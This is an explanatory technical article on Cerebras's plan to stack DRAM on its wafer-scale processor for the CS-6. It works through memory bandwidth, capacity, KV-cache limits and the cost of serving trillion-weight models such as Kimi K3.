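# Cerebras's CS-6 and its plan to stack DRAM on a wafer-scale chip

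## What Cerebras announced, and the terms needed to follow it

The CS-6 is a planned computer for running large AI models. Its maker, the Californian chip company Cerebras, intends to build it around a processor the size of a dinner plate and to stack DRAM, the dense memory that most computers use as main memory, directly on that processor. Cerebras previewed the plan on 25 August 2026 at Hot Chips, a yearly conference on new processors at Stanford. The conference programme, Hot Chips (2026), lists Jean-Philippe Fricker as the company's speaker, under a title about its present rack system, and the CS-6 came up at the end of the talk. Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026), a post published the same day, says that work began in 2024. It places the CS-6 after the CS-4, introduced the week before, and the CS-5, which the company is aiming for in 2027. The post gives no date, memory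 capacity or bandwidth for the CS-6, and it ends with a legal notice that actual results could differ materially from forward-looking statements. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), written live during the presentation, doesn't give these figures either, so outsiders have no specification to test.

The CS-6 would be the first Cerebras system with DRAM on the wafer itself, where all the memory so far has been SRAM, a faster kind that chipmakers build into the processor's own silicon. ServeTheHome calls it Cerebras's first use of DRAM, but the company already uses DRAM outside the wafer. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) recounts that language models soon outgrew the SRAM on Cerebras's chips and that the company had to add external DRAM. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*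 (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) reports that the CS-3, the system before the CS-4, uses a companion server with 6 terabytes of ordinary DRAM. Unlike that server's memory, the CS-6's DRAM would be close enough to the processor to supply data for every step of its work.

### A chip made from a whole wafer

Chipmakers build processors on wafers, which are silicon discs now usually 300 millimetres across. A lithography machine prints the circuits one rectangular field at a time, and each field can be at most 858 square millimetres. Blank strips called scribe lines separate the fields, and a saw later cuts along them to divide the wafer into chips. Anyone who needs more silicon than one chip provides has to connect multiple chips through packages, circuit boards and cables.

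Cerebras prints 84 identical fields in a 12 by 7 grid, runs wires across the scribe lines to connect them, and keeps the whole square as a single chip. This chip, the wafer-scale engine (WSE), measures 46,225 square millimetres, about 54 times the area of the largest field a lithography machine can print. The CS-4 uses the WSE-3T, a faster-clocked version of the third generation. Roughly half of the silicon holds SRAM, and the rest holds cores, the small processing units that do the arithmetic.

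Every wafer has some defects. A maker of ordinary chips throws away the bad ones, but Cerebras can't, because its chip is the whole wafer. Instead, it builds 970,000 cores, enables 900,000 of them, and changes the upper layers of wiring for each batch so that signals go around the faulty spots. Xie and colleagues report that nearly all the wafers are usable.

In return, cores can exchange data without it leaving the silicon. Cerebras says the wiring on one WSE-3T can carry a total of 53.5 petabytes per second, against 260 terabytes per second for the links in an Nvidia rack of 72 graphics processors (GPUs). The wafer's figure is about 200 times as high, but the comparison overstates its advantage. Xie and colleagues point out that such comparisons set traffic inside one chip against traffic between chips and assume that the data can stay on the wafer.

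The drawback is that the chip cannot get any wider. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) explains that logic and memory already take up all of the area, so more of one means less of the other, and that the industry will keep using 300-millimetre wafers for the foreseeable future. The chip can therefore only grow upwards.

### How a language model produces an answer

A large language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are numbers set during training, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. The processor combines the weights with the tokens to predict the next token.

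A model answers a request in two phases. In the first, prefill, the processor takes in the whole input at once. It can apply each weight it fetches to many tokens, so its speed is often limited by how fast it can calculate. In the second, decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time, adding each token to the text before running again to produce the next. It can't start on a token until it has the previous one, even with more hardware. Ma and Patterson describe decode as inherently sequential and therefore bound by memory.

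The KV cache links the two phases. Most language models use a mechanism called attention, in which each layer compares the newest token with the earlier ones. The layer computes two lists of numbers for every token: a key, which determines how relevant that token is to later ones, and a value, which carries what the token contributes if it is relevant. These lists do not change, so the system stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them at each step. The cache grows with every token of input and output.

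All users of a model can share one copy of the weights, but each request needs its own KV cache. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study by Nvidia's research arm, calculates that one request with a context of 64,000 tokens needs 15.75 gigabytes of KV cache on Llama 3 405B, an open model with 405 billion weights. Thirty-two such requests need 504 gigabytes, more than the weights do, which brings the total for weights and caches to 881 gigabytes.

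Model designers have been working to shrink the cache. Kimi K3, an open model with about 3 trillion weights, has 93 layers. Of these, 69 keep a small, fixed-size record for each request, however long the text becomes. The other 24 store keys and values for every token (Chieng, 2026, *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras*).

### What bandwidth limits and what capacity limits

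A memory's capacity is the number of bytes it holds, and its bandwidth is the number of bytes it can deliver per second. Decode needs a lot of both capacity and bandwidth.

Bandwidth matters because decode performs few operations on each byte it fetches. Applying a weight to one token takes one multiplication and one addition, so if the weight takes up one byte, the processor performs two operations per byte fetched. The baseline chip that Davies and colleagues model, based on Nvidia's Blackwell GPU, can perform 2.25 quadrillion operations per second and read 4 terabytes per second, so it can perform about 560 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. When serving a single user, the chip's arithmetic units would be idle more than 99 percent of the time.

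The usual remedy is batching, in which the processor fetches a weight once and applies it to the current token of many requests. Davies and colleagues find that batching 32 requests yields about 42 operations per byte for Llama 3 405B, still far short of 560. Newer hardware has not been closing the gap by itself. Ma and Patterson note that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

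So there is a floor under the time each token takes. Let W be the bytes of weights that one decode step reads, K the bytes of KV cache for each request, n the number of requests in the batch and B the bandwidth. Then:

**seconds per token ≥ (W + n × K) / B**

Each user receives one token per step, so the same expression turned upside down gives the highest possible speed per user.

Suppose a hypothetical chip has 100 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 5 terabytes per second. It runs a model with 60 gigabytes of weights, and each request carries 2 gigabytes of KV cache. With one user, the chip reads 62 gigabytes per step, which takes at least 12.4 milliseconds and allows about 80 tokens per second. With 20 users, it reads 100 gigabytes per step, which takes at least 20 milliseconds. Each user then gets at most 50 tokens per second, but the chip produces up to 1,000 in total.

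At that point the memory is full, and a twenty-first user has to wait. Doubling the bandwidth would double everybody's speed but leave no room for that user. Doubling the capacity would make room for 70 users, each at no more than 25 tokens per second. If the conversations grew until each needed 4 gigabytes of cache, the original chip could serve only ten people. Capacity limits which models fit, how long requests can be and how many can run together, while bandwidth limits how fast they run.

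Many large models are now mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative blocks of weights, called experts. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, has 256 experts. *Tri-Stack-PIM* (2026), a proposal for a stacked-memory chip, states the common rule that each new token requires the full set of weights, but these models are an exception. For a single user, W is smaller than the model, though the memory must still hold every expert because the next token may need any of them. In a large batch, different requests use different experts, so W rises back towards the model's full size.

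The formula also gives only a minimum time. Davies and colleagues add the time that chips spend waiting for one another's partial results when they share a model. They calculate that Llama 3 405B would generate 743 tokens per second for one user with a long context on 128 baseline chips. Quadrupling the bandwidth roughly triples the speed, because it shortens the reading time but not the waiting time. Beyond that, extra bandwidth adds less and less speed unless the chips also communicate faster. The model used in the study is idealised and leaves out software delays, so real systems should be slower.

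### SRAM, HBM and stacked DRAM

An SRAM cell typically uses six transistors to hold one bit. It is quick to read and sits beside the cores, but it takes up a lot of expensive silicon. A DRAM cell uses one transistor and a tiny capacitor, which stores electric charge. It is far smaller but slower to read, and it requires its own manufacturing process, so DRAM comes on separate wafers and the designer has to connect it to the processor.

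Most AI chips connect to DRAM using high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. Manufacturers stack up to 16 thin DRAM chips, link them with copper wires that run down through the silicon, and mount the stack next to the processor in the same package. Both sit on a slab of silicon called an interposer, which carries the wiring between them. HBM gets its high bandwidth mostly from having many data lines. Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips* explains that an ordinary memory module on a circuit board has 64 data lines, while one stack of HBM4, the newest generation, has 2,048, each running at about the same speed. The stack delivers about 2 terabytes per second, 40 times as much as the module.

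But all those lines have to enter the processor at its edge, so the edge's length limits how many can fit. The circuits that drive them also take up tens of square millimetres of the chip, according to *DeepStack* (2026), a study of accelerators with stacked memory.

Stacked DRAM instead lies above or below the processor, so connections can cover the whole area where the two meet. The number that fit depends on how the two are joined. The solder bumps inside today's HBM are 30 to 40 micrometres apart, and the Belgian research institute imec expects solder to reach its limit at a spacing of 10 to 5 micrometres. On a square grid, a spacing of 40 micrometres allows 625 connections per square millimetre and a spacing of 5 micrometres allows 40,000. Hybrid bonding uses no solder. The manufacturer polishes two pieces of silicon flat, presses them together and heats them until small copper pads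 in the two faces expand and join. Wafer-on-wafer bonding means joining two entire wafers this way before any cutting.

The table gives orders of magnitude for one processor of about 800 square millimetres. The capacities and bandwidths come from designs that Davies and colleagues model, not from actual products. The last row is capacity divided by bandwidth.

| | SRAM | HBM | Stacked DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
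| Position | In the processor's own silicon | Beside the processor, in the same package | Above or below the processor |
| Density | Low | High | High |
| Capacity | 0.5 GB | 100–200 GB | 40 GB |
| Bandwidth | 100 TB/s | 4–18 TB/s | 30 TB/s |
| Time to read everything once | 4 microseconds | 10–25 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |

The last row gives the minimum time to decode one token on a chip that has filled its memory and reads all of it for every token. SRAM has the shortest time, but it needs far more chips to hold a large model. By the study's figures, Llama 3 405B has about 377 gigabytes of weights, and holding them would take more than 700 chips with SRAM, 11 with stacked DRAM, or two with HBM4.

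If anything, the HBM column understates capacity, since Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra already carries 288 gigabytes. *Tasa* (2025), a paper on the heat problems of stacked-DRAM designs, cites a hybrid-bonded memory called SeDRAM at 34 gigabytes per second for each gigabit of capacity, 6.2 times the bandwidth of HBM3, with less than a quarter of the energy per bit. At that bandwidth, reading the whole memory once takes just under 4 milliseconds, which is slower than the modelled design but still much faster than HBM.

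Neither figure is close to that of the SRAM Cerebras uses now. A WSE-3T has 44 gigabytes of SRAM and, according to ServeTheHome, reads it at 43,000 terabytes per second, so reading all of it takes about one microsecond. Stacked DRAM as described above would take 1,000 to 4,000 times as long to read the same fraction of its contents. Cerebras plans to keep SRAM on the CS-6's wafer alongside the DRAM, and the machine's speed will depend heavily on which data it has to read from each.

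## Why the memory on a Cerebras wafer has stopped growing

Cerebras more than doubled the SRAM on its wafer between the first and second generations, and has added only 4 gigabytes since. Process names such as "5 nanometres" are labels for generations of manufacturing technology, not measurements of anything on the chip.

| | WSE-1 | WSE-2 | WSE-3 | WSE-3T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 | 2026 |
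| Manufacturing process | 16 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 5 nm |
| SRAM | 18 GB | 40 GB | 44 GB | 44 GB |
| SRAM bandwidth | 9 PB/s | 20 PB/s | 21 PB/s | 43.2 PB/s |

The capacities of the first three generations come from Xie and colleagues, and the first generation's bandwidth comes from *Cerebras Unveils Wafer Scale Engine Two (WSE2)*. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026) supplies the later figures.

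Bandwidth doubled in the last column because Cerebras doubled the clock speed. The WSE-3T has the same transistors, cores and SRAM as the WSE-3, and Gear Live's *Cerebras Built a Chip the Size of a Dinner Plate* (2026) reports that the clock rose from about 1.4 to 2.8 gigahertz. Each core reads from the SRAM next to it on every clock tick. Dividing 43.2 petabytes per second by 900,000 cores and 2.8 billion ticks gives about 17 bytes per core per tick, the same as on the older version. A faster clock makes the cores read more often but adds no memory. It also needs more electricity, and Cerebras' *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster* says the CS-4 delivers twice as much power to each wafer.

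### SRAM cells that no longer shrink

For most of the history of computing, each new manufacturing process made transistors smaller, so more memory fit in the same area. Logic circuits are still shrinking, but SRAM cells have almost stopped. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Cerebras's chips. Xie and colleagues report that an SRAM cell in N3E, the most common version of TSMC's 3-nanometre process, is no smaller than one at 5 nanometres. They expect the same at 2 nanometres and beyond. Even if a later process made the cells a tenth smaller, the area that now holds 44 gigabytes would hold only about 49.

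Xie and colleagues see an early sign of this in the small step from 40 gigabytes on the WSE-2 to 44 on the WSE-3, but that step also reflects Cerebras's choice to put most of the new transistors into logic. The core count rose from 850,000 to 900,000, so the memory per core hardly changed, at 47 and 49 kilobytes. The transistor count rose much more, from 2.6 trillion to 4 trillion. At six transistors per bit, SRAM accounts for about 1.9 trillion of them on the WSE-2 and 2.1 trillion on the WSE-3, while everything else grew from roughly 0.7 trillion to 1.9 trillion. A different division might have given the WSE-3 more memory.

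### A full wafer, half of it memory

Cerebras's chip has had the same area, 46,225 square millimetres, since the first generation. It is a square about 215 millimetres on a side, and its diagonal is about equal to the wafer's diameter, leaving almost no room for a larger square. Even a chip that covered the entire wafer would have only 1.5 times the area and hold about 67 gigabytes of memory at today's density.

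No new area is available, so extra SRAM has to displace cores. The present 44 gigabytes take up about half of the chip, or 23,100 square millimetres, so each gigabyte needs about 525 square millimetres. On the other half, that much area holds the logic of some 20,000 cores. Adding 22 gigabytes would displace half of the cores, and a total of 88 gigabytes would cover the whole wafer, leaving no room for cores.

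The wafer can't easily spare those cores. Cerebras advertises 125 quadrillion operations per second for the WSE-3, but Xie and colleagues note that this assumes the chip can skip seven of every eight calculations because a weight is zero. Without that assumption, the figure is 15.6 quadrillion. Since the SRAM delivers 21 quadrillion bytes per second, the chip can perform only 0.74 operations for each byte it reads, compared with about 560 for the GPU-like chip that Davies and colleagues modelled.

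When the WSE-3 decodes for one user, arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights, unlike on a GPU. Reading 44 gigabytes of one-byte weights takes about 2 microseconds, and applying them to one token, at two operations per weight, takes nearly 6. The WSE-3T halves both times. Cutting the number of cores in half would double the arithmetic time for the same weights. It would also reduce bandwidth, unless Cerebras redesigned the remaining cores to read more per clock cycle.

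A newer process could ease the trade-off between cores and SRAM, because logic still shrinks. If the current 900,000 cores fit into two thirds of the area they now occupy, SRAM could cover two thirds of the wafer and hold about 59 gigabytes. Cerebras's next chance to do this is the CS-5, which will use a new wafer. But this would add only 15 gigabytes, and the largest models need more than a terabyte for their weights.

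### Why memory outside the wafer is too slow

Cerebras's wafer has no HBM beside it, and all data enters and leaves over a network. On the CS-3, twelve Ethernet links carry a total of 1.2 terabits (150 gigabytes) per second. The CS-4 doubles this to 2.4 terabits (300 gigabytes) per second because its faster clock also speeds up the wafer's external connections (Xie, Shan and Chu, *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, 2026). A single Blackwell GPU can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with its neighbours.

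At these speeds, the CS-4 would need the following times to replace the contents of the SRAM from outside and to read them once from inside:

**over the link: 44 GB ÷ 300 GB/s ≈ 0.15 seconds**

**from SRAM: 44 GB ÷ 43,200,000 GB/s ≈ 1 microsecond**

The link is about 144,000 times slower than the SRAM. If the wafer had to fetch 44 gigabytes of weights over the link for every token, it would produce fewer than seven tokens per second. Cerebras has measured more than 4,400 tokens per second per user on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, according to Gear Live. At that rate, the link can bring in 68 megabytes between tokens, or about 0.15 percent of what the SRAM holds.

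Delay is also a problem, even for small messages. A message takes at least 2 microseconds to pass directly between two CS-4 wafers and 3 microseconds through network switches. In 2 microseconds, a wafer can read its entire SRAM about twice.

Cerebras therefore leaves the weights in place and uses pipeline parallelism, in which each wafer holds different layers of the model and sends only its intermediate results, called activations, to the next. Activations are so small that the time needed to send them depends almost entirely on latency rather than bandwidth. Xie and colleagues report that Cerebras says it does not need more off-wafer bandwidth for language models. That is reasonable as long as the weights and caches are already in SRAM, but keeping them there means that a larger model needs more wafers.

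### Why Cerebras can't simply add more links

The chip has low bandwidth at its edge because of how Cerebras makes it. The wires between its 84 fields join up only because every field has the same pattern, so Cerebras can't add a transceiver, the circuit that drives a fast external link, to one field without adding it to all 84. The grid is 12 fields wide, so a transceiver along the top of the pattern would be next to the chip's upper edge in only 12 fields. In the other 72, it would be inside the wafer with nothing to connect to.

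Xie and colleagues give the size of a 5-nanometre transceiver as 1 to 3 square millimetres, which allows a rough estimate of the area Cerebras would need. Matching the 2 terabytes per second of a single HBM4 stack would take 160 links of 100 gigabits per second, or 14 in each of the 12 fields along the top. Repeating them in every field makes 1,176 transceivers, which would cover between 1,200 and 3,500 square millimetres, or up to 8 percent of the wafer. Matching eight stacks, which is becoming the norm for a large GPU, would take between a fifth and three fifths of the wafer and still be 2,700 times slower than the SRAM.

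Each transceiver would also make a hole in the regular mesh of wires that carries data between cores, and traffic would have to go around it. The transceivers' circuits are sensitive to electrical noise from nearby logic, so they need empty space around them.

Printing a different pattern at the edges would avoid the waste, but the manufacturer would have to change masks (the templates for the circuit pattern) partway through a wafer, and the fields would still have to connect. Xie and colleagues consider that unworkable. Cerebras is also working on an optical wafer that would carry data out through the chip's face instead of its edges.

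### What an external memory server can do

The CS-3's companion server has two AMD processors and 6 terabytes of DDR5, the current standard type of DRAM module. That is about 136 times the capacity of the wafer's SRAM. Cerebras uses this memory for KV-cache offload, which means moving a request's cache out of the SRAM and bringing it back later. For example, moving the cache to the server while a user reads an answer can free space on the wafer for someone else. When the user replies, the system can copy the cache back instead of processing the whole conversation again.

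This works because the copying happens once per reply. If one wafer's share of a request's cache is 1 gigabyte, loading it over the CS-3's link at full speed takes 6.7 milliseconds, which adds less than 7 microseconds per token to a 1,000-token answer. Xie and colleagues put the CS-3's speed at about 2,000 tokens per second per user on frontier models, or 500 microseconds per token, so the extra time would hardly matter.

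The server can't replace SRAM during decode because attention rereads the cache for every new token. If that gigabyte had to cross the link each time, the request could run no faster than 150 tokens per second, and other requests doing the same would have to share the link. Chieng therefore says that every request in progress needs its own cache in the SRAM of each wafer that holds a layer with a growing cache. The 6 terabytes let Cerebras keep more conversations ready but don't increase how many it can answer at once.

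Cerebras now makes similar one-time transfers from other companies' processors. *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) describes a system in which AMD GPUs handle prefill and send the finished KV caches to CS-3 wafers for decode. In production, it generated five times as many tokens per megawatt as CS-3s alone. The improvement comes from relieving the wafers of prefill, which needs a lot of arithmetic. The caches still have to fit in the wafers' SRAM. *NVIDIA and Cerebras split an AI answer between two machines* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports a similar design with Nvidia's GB300 racks, announced on 1 December, and notes that it puts the network on the critical path, so a slow transfer would delay the start of the answer.

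A more radical division would keep the caches off the wafer even during decode. Chips with HBM would store them and calculate attention, and the wafers would do the rest of each layer's work. Cerebras says it supports this arrangement, and Xie and colleagues regard it as one way around the CS-4's small memory. Only activations would have to cross the network, but they would cross it twice for every layer whose cache is off the wafer. Kimi K3 has 24 such layers, so each token would require 48 crossings. At 3 microseconds each, these would add 0.14 milliseconds, more than half of the 0.25 milliseconds that a token takes at the 4,000 tokens per second Xie and colleagues expect from the CS-4.

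## What 44 gigabytes per wafer costs when serving a large model

Weights and KV caches have to stay in SRAM during decode, so a model's size largely determines how many wafers it needs. In October 2026, Chieng showed how Cerebras would place Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on WSE-3T wafers. The example simplifies what Cerebras does in production, but its inputs are public, so anyone can check it.

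### Fitting Kimi K3 onto wafers

Chieng rounds the model up to 3 trillion weights and stores each in 4 bits, or half a byte:

**3 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.5 TB**

**1.5 TB ÷ 93 layers ≈ 16 GB per layer**

Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*, gives 2.8 trillion weights, which would take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. The 4-bit format also stores an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, which raises the total to 1.49 terabytes. According to erenyeager-1, a developer who published a miniature copy of the model for testing software, only the experts use this format, so the true figure is probably a little higher.

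Two 16-gigabyte layers fit on a 44-gigabyte wafer, with 12 gigabytes to spare. The 69 linear-attention layers keep fixed-size records, so Cerebras can put two of them on each wafer. The other 24 are full-attention layers, whose caches grow, so Chieng gives each one its own wafer and leaves the remaining 28 gigabytes for KV caches.

**69 ÷ 2 = 34.5, rounded up to 35 wafers**

**35 + 24 = 59 wafers**

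A CS-4 rack holds three wafers, so the 59 wafers for Kimi K3 would need 20 racks. Xie and colleagues estimate that each rack draws 125 to 135 kilowatts, so 20 would draw about 2.6 megawatts. They expect the parts for a CS-4 wafer to cost about as much as those for a CS-3, which they estimated in May at $450,000, including the companion memory server. At that price, the parts for all 59 wafers would cost about $27 million, before Cerebras adds any profit.

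The 59 wafers together have 2.6 terabytes of SRAM. Weights fill 58 percent of it, and KV caches can use another 26 percent. The remaining 16 percent is mostly leftover space on the linear-attention wafers, where each wafer has too little room for a third layer. If Cerebras could pack the weights perfectly and ignore the caches, 35 wafers would be enough.

One deployment suggests these proportions are realistic. Cerebras serves Kimi K2.6, an earlier model with a trillion weights, on about 20 CS-3 systems, according to VentureBeat. The weights alone would fill 12, so the deployment uses about 1.7 times the minimum, the same ratio as above.

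Most of this expensive memory holds weights that a given token doesn't use. Kimi K3 applies only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights to each token, or less than 4 percent, because it uses 16 of the 896 experts in a layer. All 896 must still be in SRAM on the same wafer. Xie and colleagues think the links between wafers are too slow for Cerebras to spread one layer's experts across several of them.

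### How many requests can run at once

The 28 gigabytes left on each full-attention wafer limit how many requests can be served at once. Kimi K3 compresses its KV cache. Each full-attention layer has 96 attention heads, which work in parallel and each compare tokens differently. The layer stores one shared list of 576 numbers per token, from which the heads derive what they need, rather than separate keys and values for each head. Chieng assumes 8 bits per number, so each token takes up 576 bytes in each of these layers.

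Let M be a wafer's SRAM, L the size of one layer's weights, T the number of tokens in each request and c the bytes of cache per token. Then:

**requests ≤ (M − L) / (T × c)**

Chieng assumes an average request of 256k tokens, or 262,144:

**(44 GB − 16 GB) / (262,144 × 576 bytes) = 28 GB / 0.151 GB ≈ 185 requests**

This limit applies to the whole installation, not to each wafer, because every request needs a cache on all 24 full-attention wafers. The 59 wafers together can serve about 185 requests at a time, or roughly three per wafer.

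The limit falls in proportion as requests get longer:

| Tokens per request | Cache per full-attention layer | Maximum simultaneous requests |
|---|---|---|
| 96,300 | 55 MB | 504 |
| 142,000 | 82 MB | 342 |
| 262,144 | 151 MB | 185 |
| 1,048,576 | 604 MB | 46 |

The top two rows use lengths from real traffic. Xie and colleagues collected about 432,000 requests from coding agents, programs in which a model writes and runs code over many steps, and found a median length of 96,300 tokens. *Kimi K3* (2026), from SemiAnalysis, which also published Xie and colleagues' articles, reports a median input of 142,000 tokens in a later set of recorded coding sessions. Cerebras has designed its service around an average of 64,000. Xie and colleagues attribute this lower figure to the 128,000-token limit on Cerebras's public service, which keeps longer requests out of its statistics. Their own sample is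 biased toward long requests, since coding agents send much longer inputs than most people who chat with a model. The bottom row uses the longest context Kimi K3 accepts.

All four limits are optimistic because they are calculated as if caches could fill all 28 gigabytes, with no room needed for programs or intermediate results. The linear-attention wafers are not the bottleneck. Each of their layers stores a 128-by-128 table of numbers for each of its 96 heads, which takes 6.3 megabytes per request at 4 bytes per number. A wafer with two such layers has 12 gigabytes to spare, enough to hold these tables for about 950 requests.

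Newer attention methods don't necessarily raise the limit. Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. Its 24 other layers now read at most 2,048 selected tokens at each step instead of the whole text, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. This saves time, but the system still has to store all the tokens because the next step may select different ones.

### Keeping the pipeline full

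A request can't start on its next token until the last wafer has finished the current one. If Cerebras served only one request at a time, 58 of the 59 wafers would be idle at any moment. It therefore sends other requests in behind the first, so that while wafer 3 works on request A, wafer 2 works on request B and wafer 1 on request C.

Each pipeline stage can also process a small group of requests at once, called a micro-batch. Larger micro-batches produce more tokens in total but slow each request. The number of requests in progress is roughly the number of stages times the micro-batch size, so with 59 stages and 185 requests, each micro-batch would have about three.

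At the full context of about a million tokens, only 46 requests fit, so at least 13 of the 59 wafers would always be idle. In practice, the shortage would start at shorter contexts, because Chieng says Cerebras uses many more stages than wafers in production. If each of the 93 layers were a stage, the pipeline would need 93 requests to stay full, and they would fit only if they averaged less than about 520,000 tokens.

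Xie and colleagues object that this way of working defeats the purpose of a wafer, which is to serve a few users very fast. The objection is fair for the installation as a whole, which needs dozens of users to be efficient. But each wafer still handles only a few requests at a time, which is when its high bandwidth helps most, and the other requests in the pipeline don't have to slow a user down.

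### What each hop adds

After the last wafer produces a token, the result has to return to the first wafer, so each pass through the model takes 59 hops. At about 2 microseconds per direct hop, these add:

**59 × 2 microseconds = 118 microseconds**

The total would be 177 microseconds through network switches, at 3 microseconds per hop. Even if the wafers computed instantly, the pipeline could make at most about 8,500 passes per second for one user over direct links, or 5,600 through switches. Cerebras promises 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second or more for models of this size, or 500 to 1,000 microseconds per token at those two speeds. If each pass produced one token, direct hops would take up 12 to 24 percent of that time.

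By comparison, applying 104 billion weights to one token would take only about 7 microseconds if every core could share the work. This estimate excludes attention, which takes longer as the text grows. Even so, much of the time per token is probably lost to delays inside the wafers and to idle cores.

Speculative decoding can spread the delay from the hops over several tokens. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass and keeps those consistent with its own predictions. vLLM is a widely used program for serving models, and its developers' post *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) gives results for a draft model trained to work with Kimi K3. Each pass yielded an average of 4.73 tokens for coding and similarly predictable tasks and 2.61 for creative writing. At those rates, 118 microseconds of hops would add about 25 and 45 microseconds per token,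 respectively. Cerebras already uses speculative decoding for Kimi K2.6.

The messages are small in most models. Kimi K3 represents each token between layers as a list of 7,168 numbers, or 14 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, and a CS-4 link can send that in 0.05 microseconds. But Kimi K3 also has attention residuals, which let later layers use the results of up to eight earlier blocks of layers. A wafer near the end of the pipeline may therefore have to pass on nine lists per token instead of one, which takes 0.43 microseconds.

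If the model checks eight tokens at once, as in vLLM's setup, the 72 lists, nine per token, total about a megabyte and take 3.4 microseconds to send, longer than the hop's delay. Cerebras could hide much of this transfer time by sending the older results ahead while a wafer is computing. Still, its claim that language models don't need more bandwidth between wafers is less convincing for Kimi K3 than for models without this feature.

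### The price of a wafer compared with HBM

DeepSeek V4 Pro is another large open model, with 1.6 trillion weights and a context of a million tokens. In August, Xie and colleagues estimated that Cerebras would need at least about 20 one-wafer systems to run it with that context, and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once. At 4 bits each, the weights alone would fill 19 wafers. The 20 extra wafers for the higher load have 880 gigabytes of SRAM, or about 3.4 gigabytes per request.

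They estimate that serving the model would take more than $20 million and 1 megawatt, but it's unclear which of the two configurations they mean. With forty systems, each would cost about $500,000 and draw 25 kilowatts. That power matches the CS-3's, and the price is close to their estimate for the CS-3's parts. With twenty, each would cost $1 million and draw 50 kilowatts, which is closer to the power of a CS-4 wafer. The price of a wafer could therefore differ by a factor of two.

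Their article in May compared 24 CS-3s with five of Nvidia's GB300 racks, which they said the same customer could get instead. Each rack has 72 GPUs and 20 terabytes of HBM. After loading DeepSeek V4 Pro, a rack would have more than 19 terabytes left for KV caches, while the 24 wafers have barely 1 terabyte for weights and caches together. Elsewhere, they put the cost of one wafer at about $1 million, the same as 16 GPUs, so 24 wafers would cost as much as 5.3 racks. If a wafer costs half as much, the money would buy fewer than three racks, but those would still have about 50 times the wafers' memory.

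For Kimi K3, a request of 262,144 tokens needs about 4 gigabytes of memory across all 93 layers. One GB300 rack could ideally hold the weights and about 4,500 such requests, compared with 185 on 59 wafers. A full rack would be slow, however, because reading the whole memory in the HBM designs described earlier takes 10 to 25 milliseconds, which limits each user to 40 to 100 tokens per second.

Smaller GPU installations run short of memory too. SemiAnalysis tested Kimi K3 on a server with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs. After loading the weights, the server had room for 3.25 million tokens of cache, enough for 12 requests of 262,144 tokens. Throughput stopped rising once more than eight sessions ran at once, because the server kept discarding caches it would soon need again. The cache hit rate was below 10 percent, although 95 percent was theoretically possible.

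But an operator can start with that single server, which costs about half as much as one wafer by the estimate above, while Cerebras needs all 59 wafers to produce any tokens. The advantage Cerebras offers in return is speed. vLLM served a single user of Kimi K3 at 118 tokens per second on 16 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, or 370 with speculative decoding.

### Whether serving from SRAM alone is economical

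Xie and colleagues wrote in May that, judging by public information, Cerebras's chips could economically serve only relatively small models. The largest model in regular production on its public service had 120 billion weights. They expected that running a model with more than a trillion weights and a million-token context on Cerebras would cost OpenAI a lot per token and produce less than 1,000 tokens per second. They conceded that compressed KV caches and enough simultaneous users might make even models this large attractive to serve.

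Their doubt about model size is out of date. Six days after the article, in *Cerebras Brings Trillion Parameter Inference to Enterprises with Kimi K2.6*, Cerebras (2026) announced customer trials of the trillion-parameter model. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had measured Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras at 981 tokens per second, 6.7 times as fast as the next-fastest cloud service, which used GPUs.

In August, OpenAI introduced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model, on Cerebras systems (*Previewing Ultrafast mode*, 2026). The service produces up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard speed. Xie and colleagues expected OpenAI to limit the context to 256k tokens to save memory. A week later, Cerebras said that the model runs on CS-3s with the same weights, precision and context configuration as OpenAI's standard service (*How Cerebras serves GPT-5.6 Sol at up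 to 750 tokens per second*, 2026).

The speed forecast has held up better, since both results are below 1,000 tokens per second. But both come from the CS-3, and the CS-4's wafers are twice as fast.

It remains unclear whether Cerebras can serve the largest models economically. The company said in August that wafer-scale SRAM "already scales economically" to them, citing GPT-5.6 Sol as an example, but it gave no cost per token. The OpenAI service shows that Cerebras can run such a model and that a major customer wants it, but not that the price covers the cost. OpenAI has so far offered the service only as a limited preview and plans to widen access as capacity grows.

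Cerebras's reported results don't show whether serving the largest models is profitable either, because they combine hardware sales with cloud services for models of all sizes. *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company gained Microsoft as a customer but was still making a loss in the third quarter of 2026. Its adjusted operating margin was −14 percent, better than the −24 percent it had forecast. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, was 20 percent. Analysts had expected 35.7 percent, according to a news brief from the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026).

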